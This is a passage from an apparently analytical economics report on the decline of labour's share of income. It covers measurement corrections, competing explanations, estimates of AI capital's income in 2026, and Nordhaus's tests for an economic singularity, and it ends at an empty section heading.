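Looking only at corporations, which have no proprietors, also avoids the problem. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2025), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, measures employees' pay as a share of the output of corporations outside finance. Its quarterly changes add up to a fall of about 1 per cent, or roughly half a percentage point, over the five quarters to mid-2025. The decline then steepened. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, these corporations' pay per unit of output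 fell by 0.8 per cent while their profit per unit rose by 18.7 per cent, so pay fell by about 16 per cent relative to profit. Some owners of these firms take their pay as profit, but this practice would have had to spread very quickly to cause such a change in a year.

### Depreciation and housing

All the measures so far are gross, so they count depreciation as part of capital's income. A net measure subtracts depreciation before dividing income between labour and capital.

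Fortune (2026) reports figures from Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, that appear to be net. They put employees' pay at 61.9 per cent, down from 66.6 per cent in 1982. Fortune describes these as shares of GDP, but that is hard to square with the Commerce Department's 51.4 per cent. The two figures agree if Swonk's excludes depreciation equal to about 17 per cent of gross income:

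51.4 / (100 − 17) = 61.9 per cent

The same calculation for the early 1980s implies depreciation of about 13 per cent. More of the country's income now goes on replacing equipment, as expected when firms buy fewer buildings and more computers and software, which wear out sooner.

| Measure | Earlier level | Recent level | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm businesses, including an estimate for proprietors | 66.2% (late 1960) | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) | 13.5 |
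| Employees' pay, share of gross income | 58% (1980) | 51.4% (third quarter of 2025) | 6.6 |
| Employees' pay, apparently a share of net income | 66.6% (1982) | 61.9% (reported February 2026) | 4.7 |

The last two rows cover nearly the same years, and subtracting depreciation makes the fall about 30 per cent smaller. Labour's net share was also not at a record low, at least until early 2026, since Fortune notes that it had been lower at some earlier dates. If depreciation has stayed at 17 per cent, the drop to 49.6 per cent of gross income would have lowered the net share to about 60 per cent by the third quarter.

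The gross share is closer to what the task models describe, because a firm deciding whether to replace a worker compares the wage with the full cost of a machine, including its depreciation. The net share is better for judging who is getting richer.

Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) applied the net measure to the large rich economies since 1948. Capital's net share fell until the 1970s and then rose by more than it had fallen. Rognlie found that the overall increase came entirely from housing. In the rest of the economy, the fall and the rise roughly cancelled out.

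Rognlie's finding is a serious objection to the idea that capital in general has been gaining on labour since the war. It is less relevant to the decline in labour's share in America since 2001. The bureau's series already excludes owner-occupied homes, so more expensive housing cannot explain much of the fall, and Rognlie wrote before the post-pandemic drop.

### Software, research and payment in shares

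Treating software and research as costs rather than investments can remove the decline in America's labour share altogether. Suppose a firm sells goods worth $100 million, buys nothing from other firms and pays its staff $60 million, of which $10 million goes to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Under the old rules the software was a cost, so output was $100 million and labour's share was 60 per cent. Under the present rules it is an investment, which the firm has in effect produced and sold to itself. Output is therefore $110 million, pay is still $60 million, and labour's share is 54.5 per cent.

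American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and revised the earlier figures to match. The revisions lower labour's share by more in later years, because firms have devoted a growing part of their spending to software and research. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found that this effect accounts for the entire decline in the American labour share since 1929.

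The decline is at least partly real, because software and research produce income for years after a firm has paid for them. It is harder to say whether all of that income belongs to capital, as it does in the accounts. If a programmer accepts a low salary in return for a stake in the company, part of the later profit is deferred pay.

The rule also matters for AI, because the accounts can treat training a model as investment. If such training added investment equal to 1 per cent of business output and total pay stayed the same, labour's share would fall from 52.8 to 52.3 per cent before the model replaced any workers.

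Payment in shares creates a similar difficulty. The accounts record much of it as wages when employees receive shares or exercise their options, but they miss some of it and record the rest long after the work. In *Human Capitalists*, Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan counted equity-based pay as labour income for highly skilled workers, which removed more than half of the fall in labour's share since the 1980s. Their adjustment is debatable because part of the gain on a share is a return for bearing risk, which any shareholder would earn.

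These corrections can't be added together. Two each remove about a third of the decline, one removes more than half and another removes all of it, so their sum would be more than twice the actual fall. They start from different series and years, and they overlap. The founder of a software company, for example, could appear in the research on owners' profits, on software investment and on equity pay. Barr judges that changes in how income is assigned to labour and capital explain part of the fall, and that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

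### Other countries

Early international studies found declines in most countries. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported in its 2012 *Employment Outlook* that the median labour share among its members fell from 66.1 per cent in the early 1990s to 61.7 per cent in the late 2000s. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman looked at corporations in 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. Labour's share fell in 42 of those countries, and the global share fell by about 5 percentage points.

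Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton challenged this picture in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020). They pointed out that countries define the corporate sector differently in their national accounts. American corporations own little housing, but elsewhere the corporate sector can include a lot of rented housing and some self-employed people. Rising rents then look like a shift of income from workers to companies. After they made the figures comparable, labour's share still fell in the United States but was roughly stable in most other major economies.

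The measured fall also depends on the starting year. In France, labour's share rose during the 1970s, fell back in the 1980s and has been fairly level since, so a study that begins in 1980 will find a large fall and one that begins in 1990 almost none. Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon made this argument about several countries in *Labor Shares in Some Advanced Economies* (2019), and found no general decline after correcting for starting dates, self-employment and housing. Britain has also had no clear lasting fall since the early 1990s.

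The American Prospect takes the older view that the European Union has seen a shift similar to America's, and puts the EU's labour share about four percentage points higher. But it puts the American share at 70 per cent in 1947, well above the peak in the bureau's series, so it seems to use a different measure. Differences in definition may also explain part of the four-point gap.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimated in its September 2024 update on employment that labour's share of global income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004, to 52.3 per cent. About 0.6 points of the fall came between 2019 and 2022, after which the share was flat. The estimate includes the self-employed, who make up a large part of the workforce in poor countries, where their pay is especially hard to measure. A fall of 1.6 points over 20 years is small compared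 with the uncertainty in measuring that pay, and smaller than the fall in American employees' share of gross income in the past year.

### How much of the fall remains

Under present accounting rules, labour's share of income in the United States has fallen since about 2001, though probably by a good deal less than the headline series implies. Treating software and research as ordinary costs rather than investment removes even this decline, so no long-run decline remains under every correction. The evidence for a fall throughout the rich world is much weaker, and depends on how each country's accounts treat housing and on the starting year.

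The American fall over the past year is harder to explain away. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, employees' share of gross domestic income fell by 1.8 percentage points, the bureau's measure of labour's share in nonfarm businesses fell by at least a point, and corporate pay fell sharply relative to profit. These measures share some source data, and revisions could change them by a few tenths of a point. But they treat the self-employed differently and cover different parts of the economy.

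Software accounting is also unlikely to explain all of the drop. For it to lower labour's share from 51.4 to 49.6 per cent without any real change, firms would have had to add investment in software and research worth about 3.5 per cent of gross income in a single year, with no increase in pay. That is more than $1 trillion in an economy of roughly $31 trillion.

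## Why labour's share has fallen

Economists have blamed the fall in labour's share on cheaper machines, automation, the growth of large firms, higher markups, foreign trade and the weaker bargaining power of workers. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) reviewed this research and found that the estimated effects of these causes add up to three or four times the actual fall. Most of the fall came before generative AI, and the few studies of AI's effect on labour's share disagree about its size.

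Roughly all of the American decline came from falls in labour's share within industries, rather than from business shifting from one industry to another. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, compared the years before and after 2004 and found that labour's share fell in 16 of 20 industries.

### Cheaper machines

In their 2014 study of the global labour share, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared long-run trends across countries and found that labour's share fell more where investment goods, such as computers, became cheaper relative to consumer goods. From this pattern they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, at 1.25. They concluded that a worldwide fall of about 25 per cent in the relative price of investment goods had caused about half of the fall in labour's share.

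This explanation works only if σ is above one. In the CES function, capital's share of income is proportional to R^(1−σ), where R is the cost of using a machine for a year, relative to the price of output. The table shows the effect of a 25 per cent fall in R when capital's share starts at 36 per cent.

| σ | Capital share afterwards | Change in labour's share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
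| 0.5 | 31.2% | +4.8 |
| 0.7 | 33.0% | +3.0 |
| 1 | 36.0% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 38.7% | −2.7 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, the fall in the price of investment goods lowers labour's share by 2.7 percentage points, about half of the five-point global decline that Karabarbounis and Neiman measured. With an elasticity of 0.7, the same fall in prices would have raised labour's share by three points.

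Most estimates of σ are below one. In a 2008 survey, Robert Chirinko put it between 0.4 and 0.6, and Alwyn Young estimated 0.4 to 0.5. Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. Joachim Hubmer, however, concluded that σ is above one because labour's share fell most in industries that rely on equipment rather than buildings. Grossman and Oberfield object that this inference depends on the form of production function he assumed, and that other plausible forms would allow a σ below one.

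Karabarbounis still favours a high value of σ. He argues that many low estimates rely on wage differences and omit other factors that vary with wages. He also thinks studies of individual firms miss much of the substitution in an economy. Suppose one firm uses only workers, another uses only machines, and neither can change its method. If machines improve, customers move to the second firm, and labour's share falls as if σ were above one. This is a good reason to distrust estimates from single firms, but it applies less to Oberfield and Raval's estimate, which allows for shifts of business between factories and industries.

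Investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, yet labour's share stayed stable. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short found that the correlation across countries between falling prices of investment goods and falling labour shares disappears if researchers select the data differently or allow for changes in interest rates.

### Automation of routine work

Automation can lower labour's share even if σ is below one, because it gives machines tasks that people used to do. Karabarbounis represents this as a rise in α, the weight of capital in the production function. Capital's share is proportional to α^σ, so it rises with α whatever the value of σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10 per cent increase in α raises capital's share from 36 to 37.8 per cent.

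The best-known evidence concerns industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States, estimating each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how widely European firms in those industries used robots. Wages and employment fell in the more exposed areas relative to the others. Areas more exposed to other kinds of capital, including information technology, showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that robots replace workers in a way that most equipment does not.

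Acemoglu and Restrepo had no local data on income shares, so they could not test the effect on labour's share directly. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, who had such data for Germany, found that robots did not reduce total local employment, but that labour's share fell in the more exposed areas relative to the rest. Studies of Danish and French firms found that those that adopted robots grew, while the fraction of their revenue that went to workers fell.

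David Autor and Anna Salomons estimated the total effect of automation in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They used each industry's productivity growth as a rough measure of automation and found that labour's share fell most in the industries where productivity grew fastest. After adding the effects on suppliers, customers and the mix of industries, they attributed to automation a fall of about 7 percentage points in labour's share, which started at 67 per cent.

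Grossman and Oberfield explain why such a comparison between industries can mislead. Suppose labour's share is 65 per cent everywhere, σ is 0.65, and workers in one industry become 10 per cent more productive. That industry is too small to affect the national wage, so each unit of work costs it less, and labour's share there falls to about 64.2 per cent. But if workers in every industry become 10 per cent more productive, wages eventually rise by 10 per cent too, and labour's share returns to 65 per cent. A comparison of industries with faster and slower progress would still suggest that progress lowers labour's share, even though the national share is unchanged.

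Autor and Salomons found that 1 per cent more productivity went with a labour share about 0.58 per cent lower. This is close to the 0.54 per cent expected if progress only made workers more productive and σ were 0.65, so their results fit this innocent explanation. The same caution applies to comparisons of firms that do and don't use robots. Comparisons of whole local labour markets are more informative because they include the response of local wages, but they still miss changes that affect the entire country.

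### The growth of large firms

Labour's share can fall nationally without falling in any firm. Suppose large firms pay 50 per cent of their income to workers and small firms pay 70 per cent. If large firms grow from 40 to 60 per cent of the economy, labour's national share drops from 62 to 58 per cent.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor and four co-authors, 2020) links the fall in labour's share to the growth of the most productive firms. In the paper's model, these firms gain customers, and they have low labour shares because they can set prices further above their costs. The paper found that labour's share fell most in the American industries where sales became most concentrated in a few firms. Those industries also had faster productivity growth and larger increases in patenting.

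Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that labour's share rose in the typical American factory between 1967 and 2012, even though it fell in manufacturing as a whole. Business moved towards factories with low labour shares, and labour's share in those factories fell as they grew. The combination of the two accounts for the whole decline, which the movement of business alone does not explain.

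This pattern shows where the fall happened but not why the large firms pulled ahead. Cheaper computing may be one reason, since large firms have more to gain from software that coordinates many sites. Danial Lashkari and colleagues tested this explanation with French data from 1995 to 2007. In their model, cheaper computing moved business to large firms with low labour shares, but it also raised labour's share within firms. Overall, it did not reduce labour's share, because the economy-wide σ was not above one.

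### Higher markups

As in the grain economy, a higher markup of price over marginal cost lowers labour's share even if technology does not change.

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup in the United States rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016, almost entirely because of firms whose markups were already high. If technology had not changed, the rise would have cut labour's share of revenue by a quarter, for example from 60 to 45 per cent, which is much more than the measured decline.

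Their method infers markups from the gap between sales and the cost of goods sold. James Traina pointed out that this cost excludes marketing and management, on which large firms spend heavily, and found a much smaller rise in markups when he included them. Raval found that markups estimated from spending on labour and from spending on materials moved in opposite directions over time, although both should measure the same thing. One possible reason is that technological change reduced the need for labour, which could show up in these estimates as a rise in market power.

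Simcha Barkai instead estimated what firms would have to pay to rent their capital, subtracted that and wages from income, and treated the remainder as pure profit. Pure profit's share of corporate income rose by 13.5 percentage points between 1984 and 2014, while the share covering the cost of capital fell by about a fifth. But the estimated cost of capital depends heavily on interest rates, which were unusually high around 1980. The same method implies that pure profit was even larger before that, when labour's share was high. The method also counts the return on any unrecorded asset, such as an unmeasured investment in software, as profit.

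Karabarbounis accepts that markups have risen and reduced labour's share, but says an increase as large as the one De Loecker's team found "does not make economic sense". He and Neiman estimated the worldwide rise in markups at about 6 percentage points, enough to explain the half of the decline in labour's share that they did not attribute to cheaper investment goods.

Evidence that competition has weakened is also mixed. In many industries, a few firms now make a larger share of national sales, but several studies find that local markets have become less concentrated as national chains enter towns that once had a single shop. In manufacturing, concentration has been stable or falling when researchers count imports.

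### Trade and offshoring

Imports could lower labour's share if firms move their most labour-intensive work abroad. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that labour's share fell more in American industries whose exposure to imports increased most between 1993 and 2010. But those industries might also have automated quickly, which could explain the fall. Christian vom Lehn used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth caused by changes outside America, and still found that imports were associated with a lower labour share. Autor and his co-authors, however, found that labour's share fell no more in the manufacturing industries most exposed to Chinese imports than in others.

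In the simplest theory of trade, rich countries specialise in goods that need a lot of capital and poor countries in goods that need a lot of labour. This theory also wrongly predicts that labour's share will fall in rich countries and rise in poor ones. Karabarbounis notes that it fell in China, India and Mexico too. Trade could still have reduced labour's share everywhere in other ways, for example by making imported machinery cheaper, but that effect again depends on σ.

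Higher raw material prices may also have reduced labour's share. Juan Manuel Castro-Vincenzi and Benny Kleinman found that labour's share fell by 6.2 percentage points more in an industry with an average rise in the price of its imported materials than in one with no rise. Growth in China may have caused much of the price increase in the early 2000s. This explanation fits the date when the American decline began better than most do, though the evidence for it also comes from comparing industries.

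### Weaker bargaining power

Unions represented about a third of American private-sector workers in the 1950s and only 6 per cent of workers by 2019. Henry Farber and colleagues found that states with more union members have had higher labour shares since 1929. To test whether unions caused the difference, they looked at increases in membership that followed two federal decisions, and found the same relationship. The decisions were the Wagner Act of 1935, which gave workers a legal right to organise, and the creation of a wartime labour board in 1942.

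If firms can freely choose how many people to employ, a union that raises wages raises labour's share only when σ is below one. If wages rise by 10 per cent and σ is 0.5, firms cut employment by about 5 per cent relative to capital, and workers' income rises relative to capital's. If σ is 2, they cut it by about 20 per cent, and workers' income falls relative to capital's. Cheaper machines reduce labour's share only if σ is above one, so they and weaker union wage bargaining cannot both have lowered the national share. Unions could also have kept labour's share up by resisting automation, whatever the value of σ.

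The timing and the international evidence give weaker support to the view that the decline of unions reduced labour's share. Union membership fell fastest after the mid-1970s, a quarter of a century before the main American decline in labour's share. According to Karabarbounis, labour's share has also fallen in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers most workers.

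Employers might instead have gained power because workers have fewer firms to choose from. Many studies find that wages are lower where a few employers dominate. But most research finds that local labour markets have become less concentrated over recent decades, so this kind of power may explain low wages but not the fall in labour's share.

### Why the explanations cannot be added

Many of these studies measure different stages of the same process. Better computing might let large firms expand, which raises concentration and markups. It might also make suppliers abroad easier to coordinate, and the threat of moving production could then weaken unions. Separate studies of markups, offshoring and unions could each attribute part of labour's loss to their own subject, even if all three changes began with computing. Grossman and Oberfield complain that researchers have found many immediate causes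 and "precious few fundamental ones".

The estimates also add up to too much, with three of them alone accounting for about twice the actual fall. De Loecker's team concluded that markups could explain the American decline, and Barkai attributed most of it to rising concentration. Glover and Short attributed 59 per cent of the decline since 1980 to an ageing workforce, because older workers change jobs less often and so have less power to demand higher pay.

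Publication bias probably makes the problem worse. Economists who want to explain a decline look for forces that lower labour's share, and may abandon projects that find forces that raise it. Some forces must have raised labour's share, but they receive little attention.

In September 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala nonetheless attributed about 40 per cent of a 7.5-point fall since the 1990s to measurement, and the remaining 4.5 points mostly to higher markups, automation and weaker bargaining power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*). These causes are plausible, but the same overlap makes it hard to separate their effects.

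Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible underlying cause, working through cheaper capital and changes in product markets. He acknowledges that other economists may disagree and that there is no strong consensus. His main argument is that labour's share has fallen in very different countries, so the cause is probably something they have in common. Across 27 countries with data since 1980, he finds a median decline of 6.7 percentage points.

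That argument depends on the evidence for a worldwide decline. If Gutiérrez and Piton are right that labour's share outside housing has been roughly stable in most other rich countries, technology explains the American decline less well, because those countries use the same computers and robots. Causes particular to the United States, such as its competition policy or the collapse of its unions, would then deserve more weight.

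### What AI has added

Generative AI cannot have caused most of the decline. Labour's share of American business income had already fallen at least nine points from its 1960 peak when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argued in September 2026 that even the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg reports that Daco attributes the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic. Daco still thinks labour's share could fall below 50 per cent if the gains remain concentrated in a few firms.

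Industry data support his view of productivity. Output per hour grew by about 1.3 per cent a year between 2013 and 2019 and by 2.4 per cent a year after 2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested whether AI was responsible for the faster growth. It used six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut labour after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. The industries that cut labour most were those that had kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic.

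This result rules out an effect of AI large enough to show up across whole industries by 2024, though there could still be effects in particular firms or later on. The study also did not measure labour's share, which higher productivity lowers only if pay fails to keep up.

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, did find an effect on labour's share. They used records covering nearly all American employers from 2017 to 2024 and compared the same industries in different states. The oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other staff in Texas than in Oklahoma, so AI could affect it differently in the two states. The paper estimates that output was 7 per cent higher where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. Employment rose by 4 per cent where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and did not change significantly where AI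 can do tasks alone.

In an article about the research, Makridis and Johnston instead put the rise in output at 10 per cent and the rise in total pay at 4.8 per cent. If labour starts with 60 per cent of income, workers then receive 29 cents of each extra dollar. The article says this lowers labour's share by five percentage points, but the figures imply a smaller fall:

60 × 1.048 / 1.10 = 57.2 per cent

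That is a drop of 2.8 points. The article may have mistaken the 5.2 per cent gap between the growth of output and pay for a fall in labour's share, measured in percentage points. If output rose by only 7 per cent and pay still rose by 4.8 per cent, labour's share would fall by 1.2 points and workers would receive 41 cents of each extra dollar.

AI may also not have caused all of this. The effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early gains to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, but few firms had used such tools for long. The pandemic was also changing the same industries at the time. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that exposure to AI could be correlated with pandemic over-hiring or the ease of working from home, and that results can depend on the measure of exposure used. Johnston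 and Makridis remove shocks that affect a whole state or a whole industry in a given year, but not shocks to one industry in one state, such as one that affected programmers in Texas oil companies more than those in Oklahoma. Their method also removes any effect that AI has on an industry nationwide, so it cannot show how much AI has changed the national labour share.

European evidence covers an earlier kind of AI. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) studied 273 regions between 2000 and 2017 in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*. They measured AI innovation by counting patents in fields such as machine learning and speech recognition, and controlled for other patents, investment, productivity and the size of manufacturing. Each doubling of a region's AI innovation was associated with a 0.5 to 1.6 per cent lower labour share. They estimate that AI may have lowered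 labour's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points in total, from an average of 52 per cent.

Even the upper figure is small, and patents are an imperfect guide to automation because they show where firms invent AI rather than where they use it to automate tasks. The data also predate generative AI. The study suggests that AI may affect different people from those replaced by robots, because highly and moderately educated workers lost more of their income share than the least educated. In a follow-up, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) found that AI reduced spending on highly skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7 per cent on average.

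Studies of firms and workers can detect changes that disappear in industry averages, but they rarely measure labour's share. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tracked the exposure of tasks to AI from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour fell in the exposed tasks, while firms that adopted AI grew faster. These are the displacement and productivity effects of the task models, and their net effect on labour's share depends on how much of the extra income went to wages. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no significant effect on workers' pay or hours. They compared users with non-users in the same occupation, so they could not detect a change that affected both groups alike.

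More recent data cover jobs only. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) followed employment to mid-2026 and found that differences linked to AI appeared mainly in the number of jobs rather than in base pay, though it does not claim that AI caused them. The studies that estimate an effect on labour's share stop in 2017 and 2024, so they cannot show whether AI contributed to the sharp American fall between 2025 and 2026.

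## AI capital's income today and the tests for a singularity

AI capital probably earns a little over 1 per cent of American gross income in 2026, though the true figure could be half or twice that. This is too little to explain most of the recent fall in labour's share. Economists who test for an approaching singularity look at a wider set of figures, which show a rising capital share and a growing stock of software, but no lasting acceleration in growth.

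### Why investment is not income

Most figures quoted for the AI boom measure investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending on AI data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five companies' capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 put it at about $755 billion, or 2.4 per cent of American GDP.

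A company that buys a server for $100,000 has only exchanged cash for it. The server earns income over the following years by doing work that somebody pays for. The purchase also creates income for the people and companies that make servers, but many of them are abroad. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), finds that in quarters when computer imports rose sharply, those imports offset much of what AI investment added to American growth.

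To estimate the income, economists ask what equipment must earn each year to be worth owning:

AI capital's share = stock of AI capital × (required return + depreciation) / gross income

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years, so it loses 25 per cent of its value a year, and that investors require a return of 15 per cent. Equipment worth $100 billion must then earn $40 billion a year to cover both. If the stock were constant, owners would invest only $25 billion a year to maintain it, so income would exceed investment, but investment is larger during a rapid build-out.

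### An estimate for 2026

The stock of equipment can be worked out from past investment. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' stock before the boom at $620 billion. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year and new investment is added, it averages about $1,160 billion during 2026, including warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Counting only investment above the 2022 level gives about $540 billion. The middle row of the table also counts half of the older stock.

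| Estimate | Equipment and data centres | AI software | Return plus depreciation | Income | Share of gross income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $540 billion | $50 billion | 35% | $210 billion | 0.7% |
| Middle | $850 billion | $100 billion | 40% | $380 billion | 1.2% |
| High | $1,160 billion | $200 billion | 50% | $680 billion | 2.2% |

The shares assume gross income of $31.5 trillion. The software figures are guesses, because the national accounts do not report trained models separately. The equipment figures include data centres abroad, which makes the American share too high, but they leave out smaller companies and leased buildings. Soto and colleagues warn that capital spending could increasingly understate AI investment as the large companies lease more of their data centres.

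Owners also lose money when equally good new equipment becomes cheaper, so a full calculation adds that loss to the required return. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) prints a formula that subtracts the loss, but the paper's own definitions imply adding it. The table does not add the loss separately, because a four-year equipment life already reflects much of it.

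The method shows what AI capital needs to earn, which may be more than it does earn. In 2025, investment above the 2022 level needed to earn about $70 billion. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and cloud services that year at $72 billion, before the sellers paid for staff or electricity. That figure leaves out some AI income, such as extra revenue from better-targeted adverts. But some owners were probably earning less than they required, in the hope of earning more later.

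On all three sets of assumptions, AI capital's share rises by only about half a percentage point between 2025 and 2026. Employees' share of gross income fell by 1.8 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Even if that whole rise had come out of wages, it would explain less than a third of the fall. AI could also have contributed to the fall by raising the profits of chip makers or of the firms that use it.

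### Who receives the money

The owners of the equipment, mostly large cloud companies, receive the income first. In the middle estimate, about $240 billion of the $380 billion covers depreciation. The other $140 billion, less than half a per cent of gross income, is the return to shareholders and lenders.

Chip makers have taken in more money than any other part of the industry. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI chips brought in $180 billion worldwide in 2025, compared with $27 billion for cloud AI services, $20 billion for access to models, $19 billion for AI applications and about $6 billion for developers' tools. These revenues cover wages and materials as well as profits. The table of estimates leaves out chip makers' profits, which come from making AI capital rather than from owning it.

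Model developers own their trained models, but outside investors have so far funded most of their spending. Customers gain whatever AI is worth to them beyond its price. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI that does $3 million worth of work, the firm keeps the other $2 million as profit until competition forces it to charge its clients less. The accounts would record that profit as the law firm's capital income, without showing that it came from AI.

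Renting AI through the cloud also changes which industry appears to earn capital income. Suppose an insurer pays $60 million in wages and earns $40 million on its capital, including $10 million on its own AI servers. Capital's share of its income is 40 per cent. If it instead rents the same servers for $10 million, the payment counts as a purchase from another firm. The insurer's income falls to $90 million and capital's share to 33 per cent, while the cloud company's capital income rises. The national capital share stays the same unless the cloud company can charge more than a competitive price.

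Bontadini and colleagues found that software's share of income in American business has risen sharply since 2017, but mainly within the software industry. Digital capital's share rose only modestly elsewhere. That rise was appreciably larger when they included cloud payments, although they could not separate AI from ordinary computing.

Falling prices may limit how much income AI capital earns. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of AI services, adjusted for improvements in the models, fell by 38.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 14 to 56 per cent, because it is based on only 19 model releases. Using data on nine industries in 12 countries from 1998 to 2019, they also estimate that the elasticity of substitution between information technology and labour is about 0.6. At that value, a 10 per cent fall in the price of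 information technology lowers the technology's income relative to labour's by about 4 per cent. AI might follow the same pattern, but these data predate generative AI. AI could also still gain income by taking over new tasks, as in the task models.

### What technology firms' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter use investment to infer how productive managers expect AI to be. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. If productivity rises by a factor m, companies expand their stock by the same factor and then have more equipment to replace each year. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the model gives

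total investment = initial stock × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

The first term covers replacing old equipment in the first year, the second covers expanding the stock, and the third covers three more years of replacement. Actual and projected investment totals $2,452 billion. With an initial stock of $620 billion, this gives m of about 2.7.

They then allow for two more jumps of the same size by 2030, each with a 50 per cent chance. They chose 50 per cent to represent maximum uncertainty, rather than estimating it from data.

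| Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | AI capital's share of income | Total addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 2.7% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 6.3% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 12.9% | 58% |

Each figure in the fourth column is one third of the figure in the third column, because the model fixes capital's share of income at one third in every sector. The national capital share therefore stays at one third even if AI produces 39 per cent of output. The results show how large the AI sector might become, but not whether capital will take income from labour.

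Wachter and Wachter call the last case a "singularity", but it adds 58 per cent to GDP over seven years, or about 7 per cent a year, well below Nordhaus's marker of 20 per cent annual growth.

The calculation shows what managers would have to believe for their investment to make sense. They could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. When Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, the implied jump ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The 2027 figures, which make up over two-fifths of the total investment, are Wachter and Wachter's own estimates because no company had published a formal forecast.

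### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in American data up to 2014. His draft had seven tests, one on consumer spending and six on production. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the results of the six production tests.

| Expected before a singularity | Original result |
|---|---|
| Spending moves towards fast-improving industries | It moved slightly the other way |
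| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises | It was rising slowly |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Prices fell slowly, except for computers |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It was rising slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Only the tests of the capital share and the information capital share were positive, and both shares were changing slowly. Nordhaus calculated that if capital's share kept rising by 0.42 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. In his simulation, that share goes with 20 per cent growth.

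The same calculation with current data gives almost the same date. Capital's share of income in American nonfarm business was 47.2 per cent in mid-2026, so it would take

(80 − 47.2) / 0.42 = 78 years

and reach 80 per cent in about 2104. The answer depends heavily on the assumed pace. At the average pace since 1960, about 0.2 points a year, it would take 160 years. At one point a year, roughly the rise over the past year, it would take 33.

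There is also little reason to expect capital's share to rise in a straight line. In the CES model, the ratio of capital income to labour income grows at a constant rate if effective capital per worker does. That ratio is now 0.89 and would have to reach 4. A rise of 0.42 percentage points a year in capital's share implies that the ratio is now growing by about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, it would reach 4 in 89 years. But the model also predicts that capital accumulation will speed up, which would shorten that time.

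The negative result for the capital-output ratio is weak evidence against a singularity. Nordhaus expected capital to grow relative to output, but in his model output eventually equals cAK, so the ratio K/Y equals 1/(cA) and falls as technology (A) improves. The ratio rises only if statisticians count better machines as a larger quantity of capital. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped this test because the ratio could move either way.

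A contributor to the forum discussion thought the tests made a singularity before 2100 less likely than not, but left a meaningful chance of one soon. They also objected that the tests rely on a fairly small amount of short-term data. One result has changed since then, as productivity growth has picked up since 2022, though industry data have not shown a link to AI.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

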